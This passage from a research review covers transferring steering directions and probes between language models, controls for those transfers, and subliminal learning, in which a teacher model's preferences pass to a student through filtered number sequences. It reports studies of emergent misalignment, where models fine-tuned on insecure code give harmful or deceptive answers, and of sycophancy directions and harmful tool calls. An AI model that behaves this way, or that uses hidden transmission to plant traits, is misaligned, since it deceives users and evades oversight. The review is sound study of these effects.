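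By this measure, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept less of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined keeping at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Only three comparisons had a clear result by those rules, so the difference between reading and steering is consistent but its size is uncertain. Steering may transfer less well because the models' later layers use truthfulness differently.

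### Maps fitted on general text and on words

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on ten million tokens of general text, adding conversations for chat models. They moved directions from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The transferred directions could make the larger model write in capitals, switch to French or mention dogs. One also affected refusals about as much as the larger model's own direction did.

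For broader evidence, they used the multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes from Tan and colleagues' study. They compared the larger model's answers under carried and native steering and found high correlations for most tasks. These correlations are weak evidence that the carried direction works. At a strength of zero, the two sets of answers come from the same unsteered model and match perfectly, so at low strengths they would correlate highly even if the carried direction did nothing. Comparing how each kind of steering changed the answers would be more informative.

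Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without running any text through them. A language model stores a vector for each token, and the more closely its final activation matches a token's vector, the higher the probability it gives that token. Lee and colleagues took these vectors for 100,000 tokens and used least squares to predict one model's vectors from the other's. This requires the models to have the same tokens, so it only works within a model family.

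A map for output tokens may work in the middle layers because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a vector added to the residual stream there can still be present at the end, where it favours certain tokens. They found some direct support for this when they decoded a direction for preferring immediate rewards, such as a million dollars today over a billion in a year. After they moved it from Llama 3 8B to the 3-billion-parameter model and reversed its sign, the tokens closest to it included "wait" and "waiting".

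They used directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to steer the 8-billion-parameter model, for the same seven behaviours that Huang and colleagues tested. In most cases, changing the steering strength had much the same effect as it did with the native direction. Carried directions also reduced toxicity in four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, usually about as much as native ones. They didn't test random directions, which matters most for toxicity, because almost any disturbance that makes text less coherent could lower it. The method may also work poorly for some model families, because the arrangement of token vectors was similar across most sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3 but much less so across Gemma 2 models.

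### More flexible maps

Researchers disagree about whether a linear map is enough. Bello and colleagues describe a study by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to convert activations. Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with *affine* maps (linear maps with an offset). Like Huang and colleagues, they fitted their maps on the same data they extracted the directions from. They checked a map by replacing the target model's own activation with the converted one and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed.

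Another possible weakness is the assumption that each layer has a single counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network called MATCHA to match each target layer to a mix of source layers. It weights every source layer according to the prompt, adds up the source's activations using those weights, and converts the total into a prediction of the target layer's activations. A target layer might, for example, draw half of its prediction from layer 12 of the source and a quarter each from layers 11 and 13.

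Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked how often the converted activation for a test prompt was closer to the target model's activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other. For models of similar size, this happened 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the same network with layers paired by relative depth and 54% for a linear regression with that fixed pairing. MATCHA's advantage over fixed pairing was largest when the models came from different families. Limiting each target layer to a single source layer made the results clearly worse.

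Gains in use were smaller than gains in matching. Sudakov and colleagues applied probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions to other models' activations. When moved from smaller to larger models, the probes had a 0.69 probability of ranking a random pair of answers correctly with MATCHA and 0.66 with fixed pairing. MATCHA also transferred control of refusals better than the other methods. Because MATCHA's network isn't linear, an offset no longer cancels, so a researcher can't convert a direction once and reuse it. Instead, they have to convert the activation for each prompt with and without steering and take the difference.

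### Shared features and features without a counterpart

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a *crosscoder*, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each shared feature has one direction in Llama 3.1 8B and another in Qwen3-8B, so the crosscoder can translate directions between the two. To carry a direction from Llama to Qwen, they found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity.

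The crosscoder converted Llama's directions for being evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up into directions for Qwen. It had not learned any of these traits as a single feature, since the closest feature had a similarity of only 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for making things up. When steered with the converted sycophancy direction, Qwen flattered users in much the same way as Llama did. The main evidence is a set of example replies, which is weaker than a scored comparison with Qwen's native direction would be. The method also takes a lot of computation. Recording 100 million pairs of activations took a day on three graphics cards, and training then took about a day on one high-end card.

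The crosscoder also found directions that don't carry over. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of its features for each model alone. They found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions among Qwen's and one for American exceptionalism among Llama's. Each strongly changed its own model's answers. But when they fitted an ordinary linear map to transfer each direction to the other model, steering with it had almost no effect.

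Llama has no direction that matches Qwen's and works in the same way, but it may still encode information about the Party's positions. The Qwen finding is more reliable than the American one, because the Qwen feature appeared in every crosscoder training run, while the American feature was missing from one run in five. The two political features are not typical, since most features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

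These results are still a warning for anyone who wants to move values. In these experiments, researchers have had some success moving concepts such as truthfulness, toxicity, sentiment, sycophancy and corrigibility. Many developers train for or against these concepts, so their models may represent them similarly. Political loyalties are closer to the values on which people disagree. Fairness belongs to universalism in Schwartz's terms, but Huang and colleagues measured it by counting words for women, which tests a gender stereotype rather than concern for everyone's welfare. A direction for tradition or security would be harder to move than any of these, because the meanings of those values vary between societies.

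## Testing whether a carried direction works, and why it sometimes fails

A carried direction can change the target's behaviour even if it corresponds to nothing in the target, because a large push in almost any direction changes how a model writes. Several of the experiments on unrelated models did not compare the carried direction with a random one, so this effect could explain some of their results.

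### Recovery and control directions

Recovery compares the effect of the carried direction with that of the native one:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E is whatever steering should change, such as the share of requests a model refuses, and E₀ is its value without steering. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, steered ten chat models toward refusing harmless requests. Without steering, the models refused 2% of these requests. At one steering strength, they refused 66% with their own refusal directions and 45% with directions from other models. That gives a recovery of (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67%.

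Recovery is an unreliable measure when the native direction has little effect. If the native direction raises refusals from 2% to 4% and the carried one raises them to 5%, recovery is 150%, although neither direction has much effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore used a model as a target for refusal only if its own direction raised refusals of harmless requests by at least 30 percentage points. The model also had to refuse at least half of a set of harmful requests without steering. Mistral 7B refused 9%, so they used it only as a source.

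Recovery also can't show whether the effect is specific to the direction. For that, researchers use control directions of the same length as the carried one:

| Control | How researchers make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw a random direction in the target | Whether any push of this size has the effect |
| Orthogonal | Draw a random direction and remove the part that lies along the native one | The same, without any accidental overlap |
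| Mapped random | Draw a random direction in the source and pass it through the activation map | Whether the map turns any input into an effective push |

In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the native one, so the first two controls usually test nearly the same thing. The third tests whether the map converts very different inputs into directions along which the target's activations vary a lot, which a random direction drawn in the target would not reveal.

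### A misalignment direction that did little better than chance

Syed (2026) ran controls of this kind in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* and got a discouraging result. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, a model may give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, or insert code nobody asked for.

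Syed fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and used a text-matching rule to count how many of their answers to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure code. The count was 4 in every model before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards. This is a narrow measure of misalignment. It misses deceptive answers written in plain prose, and 15 of the 115 prompts were themselves about coding.

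For each model, Syed computed the mean difference between the final-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original versions. Subtracting this direction while the fine-tuned model ran lowered the count by 21 to 51 answers. In three of the four models, random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed the count by at most 2. In the fourth, Gemma 2, the outcome depended on which random direction Syed drew.

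Syed then used ridge regression to carry each model's direction into the other three. The carried direction lowered the count in 6 of the 12 combinations, by 13 to 46 answers. But the controls now lowered it too. Random directions achieved at least half of the carried direction's reduction in all six combinations. Orthogonal directions did so in five, as did directions from the wrong source or layer. Syed concludes that steering across models can influence behaviour but can't target the misalignment itself. Syed published the control results only as pass or fail, so a random direction might have lowered the count by half as much as the carried one, or by more than the carried one did.

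Oddly, the fine-tuned Llama hardly reacted to random pushes in the first test but reacted strongly to them in the second. Syed gave each random push the same length as the direction under test, so the most likely explanation is that the carried directions were longer than Llama's own, which made their controls longer too. Gemma's direction worked in three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none. Ranking the models by how far fine-tuning had shifted their activations gives the same order, with effect sizes of 614, 96, 24 and 19. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good "donors", but this pattern suggests they may simply have supplied longer directions. With only four models, the matching order could be a coincidence, and comparing the directions' lengths would be a better test.

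### A refusal direction across 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues got a far better result with eleven chat models from five families, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters and formed 110 ordered pairs. They carried a refusal direction, a correctness direction and a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. The refusal direction was the mean difference between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used the correctness direction to answer multiple-choice questions by choosing the answer whose activation lay furthest along it.

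They mainly asked how the texts used to fit the map affect the transfer. They fitted the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions on nine subjects. For a second map, they added unlabeled texts of the kind the direction deals with, such as harmful and harmless instructions. None of these texts were used to compute or test the direction. The table shows average recovery, except in the last column, which shows the probe's accuracy. The native probe's accuracy was 89.5%.

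| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Review probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus relevant texts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus relevant texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *Random source direction, map from ordinary questions* | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

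The negative figures mean that the direction picked correct answers less often than the model's own probabilities did.

For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues raised recovery from 54% to 102% by adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the general map. Across 100 pairs and five random draws of these instructions, 97% of the runs recovered at least 80%, and the worst recovered 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. When asked to name three jobs in computer programming, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered normally when steered with a direction carried from a Qwen model through the general map. Once the map included the added instructions, the same model replied that it couldn't help, just as it did when steered with its own direction. Making a model refuse a harmless question is a demanding test because random disturbances almost never produce a polite refusal. Carried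 directions could also weaken the models' refusals of harmful requests.

The 102% is less impressive than it looks, for much the same reason as the close agreement that Huang and colleagues found. A map fitted on both harmful and harmless instructions will convert the difference between them almost automatically. Suppose harmful instructions average (1, 1) in the source and (0, 3) in the target, while harmless ones average (0, 0) in both. A map fitted on both groups will send (1, 1) to somewhere near (0, 3), even if the models have nothing else in common. High recovery then shows that both models separate harmful from harmless instructions and that the target acts on this separation, but it is little evidence that their representations were similar in other respects. The controls don't address this, because Armstrong and colleagues passed their random source directions only through the general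 map. The 54% is better evidence of an existing similarity, because the general map was fitted without any harmful instructions.

### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to *coverage*. A map can only learn to convert a direction if the texts used to fit it vary along that direction. Mathematics problems are all equally harmless, so a map fitted on them can't learn how the target represents harm.

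Coverage is the fraction of a direction's length that remains after the ridge penalty λ shrinks it. If the data vary independently along the axes, the penalty multiplies each entry of the direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the strength of the data along that entry's axis. The strength is the sum of the squared distances between the training activations and their average, measured along that axis.

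If the penalty is 1 and the data strengths are 99 on the first axis and 0 on the second, the factors are 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 and 0/(0 + 1) = 0. The direction (1, 1) then shrinks to (0.99, 0). Coverage is the new length divided by the old, 0.99/1.41, or about 0.70. If the strength is 99 on both axes, the direction becomes (0.99, 0.99) and coverage is 0.99.

Armstrong and colleagues proved what follows from this if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, apart from random noise. On average, the carried direction then differs from the native one only because of the part that the data leave uncovered. The angle θ between them satisfies

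sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where c is coverage and κ is a number, at least 1, that depends on the two models. It is large when the true conversion from source to target shrinks this direction much more than it shrinks others. With a coverage of 0.70, the same direction can therefore transfer well or badly:

| True conversion | Native direction in the target | Carried direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
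| Leaves both axes unchanged | (1, 1) | (0.99, 0) | 0.71 |
| Shrinks the second axis to a tenth | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0) | 0.995 |
| Shrinks the first axis to a tenth | (0.1, 1) | (0.099, 0) | 0.10 |

In the second row, the uncovered axis hardly matters to the target. In the third, it is nearly all that matters.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. For refusal, coverage averaged 0.46 with mathematics problems, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the relevant instructions added. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. These cutoffs don't apply to other directions, since the general map covered the TruthfulQA direction at only 0.64 and still recovered 77%. As expected from the table above, coverage also didn't predict which pairs of models would do well with the general map; for refusal, its correlation with recovery was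 −0.05.

Low coverage can be hard to spot. The general map was trained on ordinary questions, including 600 from the same science set that Armstrong and colleagues used to test the correctness direction, yet it recovered only 16% of that direction's effect. The direction compares candidate answers, but the map was trained on the questions without them.

Coverage also explains why maps have failed on subjects they weren't fitted on. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on one of the nine subjects, it predicted the target model's activations for the other eight worse than guessing the average would. Even a map fitted on eight subjects failed on the ninth. A more flexible, nonlinear map didn't help with refusal. It also recovered 54% when fitted on the same ordinary questions, so the choice of texts mattered far more than the type of map in this experiment.

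Someone who can't collect relevant texts can still choose a better source model. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target model's activations on ordinary text with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Picking the source that caused the least change raised average recovery for refusal from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

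A map fitted on general data is sometimes enough to carry a direction between models. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers carried emotion directions between three models that process both images and text. Maps fitted on 3,000 generic photographs restored selective steering in pairs that included Mistral's Ministral 3. The controls were random rotations in place of the map and directions perpendicular to the target's own. Directions already corresponded between the other two models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and adding a map brought no improvement, probably because both were built on Qwen3 language models.

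Fitting the map on relevant text doesn't always help, either. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, describes carrying probes from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. A probe for sports news was right 71% of the time with a map fitted on general text, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, with a map fitted on the news articles themselves. The same methods worked well between two Llama models. Armstrong and colleagues had good results with models of the same sizes from the same two families as the post's Gemma and Qwen, so the problem may be how the post's author fitted the maps. In particular, Armstrong and colleagues chose the ridge penalty separately for each map by testing how well the map predicted texts left out of the fit.

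### Why the two studies disagree

Syed and Armstrong and colleagues both used mean differences and ridge regression, but differed in many other ways.

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | 11, with 1 to 72 billion parameters |
| Direction | From the original to the fine-tuned version of a model | From harmless to harmful instructions in one model |
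| Layer | Last | Halfway through, or three quarters in one model |
| Texts for the map | The 115 test prompts | 5,400 questions, with or without relevant texts |
| Ridge penalty | Always 1 | Chosen for each map |
| Tokens steered | The last token of the prompt | All tokens |
| Intended effect | Removing a habit | Producing a refusal |

Model size is the easiest explanation to check. It has some support, but being small doesn't prevent transfer. Armstrong and colleagues say that Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) found that steering across models works for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. Two of Syed's four models are smaller than this. But Armstrong and colleagues included the original chat versions of three of those four models, and directions carried into the two smallest recovered 97% and 102% of the native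 effect on refusal. A refusal direction carried from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recovered 101%.

A small source model may make transfer harder for some concepts. On the science questions, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more once the map included relevant texts, while the two smaller sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target. Agarwal's evidence on how well carried directions work overall is weak. Pinto reports that carried directions had the intended effect in 71.0% of Agarwal's cases, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The 20 ordered pairs Agarwal tested came from only five models, and the difference between carried and native directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Native directions also beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, which leaves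 little effect for carried directions to recover.

The texts used to fit the map are a more promising explanation. Armstrong and colleagues showed that these texts matter for refusal, but nobody has calculated the coverage of Syed's maps. Coverage would depend heavily on which models' activations Syed used, because the misalignment direction is a difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. If Syed fitted the maps only to activations from the original models, those activations might hardly vary along that direction, and coverage would be poor even though the prompts were relevant. Activations from both versions would include the difference, so coverage would be much higher.

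No experiment has isolated how the choice of layer affects recovery. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps predict activations less accurately at the last layer than in the middle. Maps fitted on all nine subjects explained 47% of the variation halfway through the models and 34% at the end. The researchers didn't steer at the last layer, though, so they couldn't measure recovery there.

Many kinds of disruption could stop a model from adding unwanted code, but very few would make it decline to name three jobs. This difference would also make it easier for Syed's random directions to match the carried ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because random directions did almost nothing in Syed's tests within a single model, which used the same measure. Together with longer pushes, it could account for most of the result. A researcher could test this by carrying Syed's direction at a middle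 layer, with a map that covers it, and giving the carried, native and random directions the same length.

### Whether reading transfers better than steering

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' performance above chance. Carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80% of its effect. One of the other three showed strong transfer of the probe but not of steering. The remaining two, in which the researchers carried sentiment into Qwen from the other two models, showed strong transfer of both.

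Measuring the share of above-chance performance kept makes carried probes look better than they are, because the native probes were nearly perfect. Suppose a native probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one 97% of the time, and the carried probe does so 90% of the time. The carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the performance above chance. But if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the distance between the group averages falls from 2.66 to 1.81 standard deviations, or 68% of the original separation. When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated their results this way, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation and were ahead of steering in 9 of 12 comparisons.

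Their maps, fitted on neutral text, explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations for neutral text but only 13% to 47% for texts about the two concepts. Some of the loss in steering may therefore occur because the neutral text covered those concepts poorly. Adding unlabelled reviews and answers to the text used to fit the maps, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would show how much of the loss this explains.

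The result was similar for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker extracted a direction for questions the model can't answer correctly, and steered models toward saying "I don't know". Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while carried directions had 30% to 79% of the native effect on wrong answers the target model was unsure about. Probes don't always carry over better than steering directions, however. With their general map, Armstrong and colleagues recovered only 16% of a direction that reads whether science answers are correct, but 54% of one that steers refusal.

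### Harmful actions in larger models and another language

These studies all measure what models write or how they rank answers, while *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examines their actions. Many chat models can call tools, such as programs that search records or filter job applications. A model may say it refuses a harmful request and still call the tool that carries it out.

Bonás and colleagues gave models requests that involved discrimination, privacy invasion, deception or manipulation, and recorded which tool calls they proposed. They computed a direction in which activations changed as harmful calls became more frequent, then steered away from it. To move this direction into a larger model of the same family, they fitted a map on 1,024 harmless requests that involved tools. These are the results for the larger models, each based on 40 scenarios in five languages:

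| Source and target | Harmful calls, no steering | Harmful calls, steered | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 billion parameters | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.7 points (−12.6 to −1.9) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 points (−46.5 to −23.2) |

Accuracy on 914 ordinary tool tasks fell by 0.8 points in the Ministral model and didn't change in the Llama model. Bonás and colleagues also tried a pair of Qwen models, but couldn't tune the steering strength because these models proposed no suspicious calls in the scenarios reserved for choosing it.

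Random directions changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, so the reductions probably didn't come from a general disturbance. But another control, directions computed from shuffled labels, did not always have small effects. The size of the reductions is also uncertain because language models judged which calls were harmful, and no human checked their judgments. For the large Llama, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. Bonás and colleagues found no consistent advantage for carried directions over those extracted in the larger models themselves.

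The result is hard to reconcile with a strict coverage threshold. Their map compresses a direction to 256 dimensions before converting it. In the Llama pair, this step kept only 42% of the direction's squared length, so coverage could be at most √0.42, or about 0.65. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, refusal runs with coverage that low recovered almost nothing. The lost part may matter little to the larger Llama, as in the example where the conversion shrinks the uncovered axis. A direction with low coverage may fail, but it is still worth testing.

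Bonás and colleagues also moved directions between languages within one model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a direction from the test language reduced harmful calls by 44 points on average, and a direction from another language reduced them by 20 points, 45% as much. In Hindi, directions from other languages reduced harmful calls by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the Hindi direction.

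They then combined Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi into one direction and applied it to Arabic, which they had not used for extraction or tuning. Harmful calls fell by 22 points when the direction came from labels on a compressed copy of the model's answers, and by 26 points when it came from labels on the model's own answers, though the confidence interval for the second result included zero. Only 11 scenarios had Arabic versions. The checks on ordinary tool use were all in English, so it is unknown whether steering impairs ordinary tool use in Arabic.

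These figures count proposed calls, which the researchers did not carry out. In a separate set of simulated environments where the tools did run, steering the smaller Llama away from harmful calls reduced the share of tasks with unsafe actions from 59.5% to 41.5%. Bonás and colleagues did not repeat this test with directions carried into the larger models.

### When carrying a direction is worth the trouble

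Carrying a direction requires access to the target model's activations, first to fit the map and then to steer. An outsider therefore can't extract a value direction from an open model and apply it to a closed one, though the developer of both models could.

Anyone with that access can also extract a native direction, often just as easily. Armstrong and colleagues computed refusal directions in the target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions they had added to the map. These native directions had 97% of the effect of directions computed from 128 instructions of each kind, while the carried directions had 103%. Carrying a refusal direction saves no work, because the only labelling needed to extract one is sorting the instructions into harmful and harmless.

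Carrying a direction saves more work when labels are hard to get and a few relevant texts are easy to find. With ten unlabelled film reviews added to the texts used to fit the map, the carried probe was about nine points more accurate than a probe trained in the target on ten labelled reviews. For the science questions, a carried direction did about as well as one trained on 25 labelled questions. The saving would be small for most values, because a researcher can write a hundred contrast pairs for a value such as benevolence with little effort and run them through any open model.

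The researcher also has to choose a steering strength for the target model. Armstrong and colleagues used the lowest strength at which the native direction made the target refuse at least half of the harmless requests. This method requires a native direction. Bonás and colleagues tried several strengths on separate scenarios in each larger model and rejected any that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than five points.

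## Values that pass from model to model through training data

Developers often train a *student* model on text written by a *teacher* model. They use this method, called *distillation*, to pass on skills such as programming cheaply. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can also pass on the teacher's preferences, even through text that never mentions them. They named this *subliminal learning*. It doesn't require extracting a direction or fitting a map, and it is usually unintended.

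### The experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with these steps:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
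5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

The effect can be large, but it varies widely between animals, runs and models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model as both teacher and student. Training the student on numbers generated by a teacher made to prefer owls raised the share of its answers that named owls from 1.1% to 30.7% on average. For whales, the share rose from 0.6% to 48.1%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share for owls reached 17.8%, but the shares for the other four animals stayed below 1%.

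Models can also pass on preferences through text other than numbers. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) transmitted animal preferences through lists of names, minerals and chemical elements, and through summaries of news stories. The summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time, but did not pass on a preference for giraffes at all.

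Fine-tuning settings also matter. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. Its *rank* limits how complex the change to the model can be. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. Students of a teacher that favored wolves did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank-32 student named wolves only 13% of the time when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in its training.

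Cloud and colleagues found that transmission largely failed when the teacher and student had different starting weights, which suggests that the numbers contain no message about owls that any reader could decode.

### Why a shared start pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The argument is short if training reduces the squared difference between their outputs:

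1. Training for the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output.
3. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate.
4. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is η(JΔ)·(JΔ). This is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

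The input can be about anything. If Δ was itself a small step that strengthened the trait, a student step that has a positive dot product with Δ will strengthen it too.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each of its two weights by one entry of its input and adds the results. Both models start with weights (1, 1), and training the teacher to favor owls moves its weights to (1.2, 1.1). On the unrelated input (1, −1), the student outputs 0 and the teacher outputs 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by (0.05, −0.05). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's change and the teacher's change, (0.2, 0.1), is still positive, at 0.005.

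If the student had started at (3, −1), it would output 4, and the same training step would change its weights by (−1.95, 1.95). The dot product of this change with the teacher's would be −0.195. The student's output would get closer to the teacher's, but the step would mostly reflect their different starting points and happen to go against the change that produced the trait.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits on average,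 compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the steps that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive 78% of the time. Removing this overlap from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, though the student still learned to match the spare outputs.

The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not cover most of the animal experiments with language models, in which the teacher and student differ only by an instruction.

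### The student learns a steering direction

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fill this gap by treating the instruction as a form of steering. They computed the teacher's direction as the mean difference between the original model's activations with the instruction and with a neutral one. The student's direction was the average change in its activations from fine-tuning. During training, the student's direction became increasingly similar to the teacher's. In students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

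Removing the teacher's direction from its activations while it wrote the numbers stopped students from acquiring the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction. Numbers from a model steered along that direction but given no instruction did pass the preference on. In a trained student, resetting the activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect. A single direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of subliminal learning.

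A student model can learn a preference for owls from numbers because steering along a direction also changes unrelated outputs. Suppose that steering toward owls also makes the number 087 more likely. Filtering removes mentions of owls from the teacher's text but leaves the extra 087s. The student can predict those better by shifting its activations along the same direction, which also makes it more likely to mention owls.

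On this account, a preference should pass to a student only if its direction can steer the model. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The strength of steering correlated at 0.75 with the preference students acquired, and preferences for the four animals where steering never worked did not pass on. Students also learned random directions, which carried no recognisable trait.

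The side effects should differ between unrelated models, so Blank and colleagues tested whether one model's direction helps it predict another's text. They used ten traits, four of them animals and six emotions, in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. For each trait, they steered a model with its own direction and measured

improvement = (L₀ − L₁) / L₀

where L₀ is the average prediction error per token without steering and L₁ is the error with it. If the error falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the improvement is 5%. Steering reliably helped each model predict text that it had written itself under the influence of the trait. Across models it was less reliable, and steering OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Between a chat and a reasoning version of OLMo, steering helped in every case, as one would expect if related versions share most of their directions. The test involved no training, so it measures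 how well a model can pick up the signal and not how much a student would learn from it.

### Transfer between models with different starting weights

Liu and colleagues tested whether a trait passes between unrelated chat models, using training data selected to favor transfer. A Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model each served as a teacher and wrote 40,000 number sequences. Each student trained on the 10,000 sequences from one teacher whose likelihood under the student increased most when the teacher's instruction was added. Students named owls 7% to 29% of the time when the teacher was the same model, but only 0.8% to 2.1% of the time when it was a different one.

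However, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that a shared start is not necessary. They trained thousands of students from the Pythia and OLMo families on filtered number sequences, varying what teacher and student had in common. They then counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student. The last column gives those students' median gain in percentage points.

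| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
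| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain these counts. In the fourth row, for example, 5,010 students were above every control, while chance alone would put more than 586 there only 5% of the time. But the gains are small, and they exclude the students that failed.

This is compatible with the proof, which shows that a shared start is sufficient but not that it is necessary. It is also largely compatible with the earlier failures, because a gain of one or two points in a fifth of runs is easy to miss in an experiment with a few runs. The 0.8% to 2.1% that Liu and colleagues measured could include an effect of that size. Tang and colleagues also found their strongest transfer between Pythia models after training the students for so long that they became worse at ordinary text, though some transfer was detectable much earlier.

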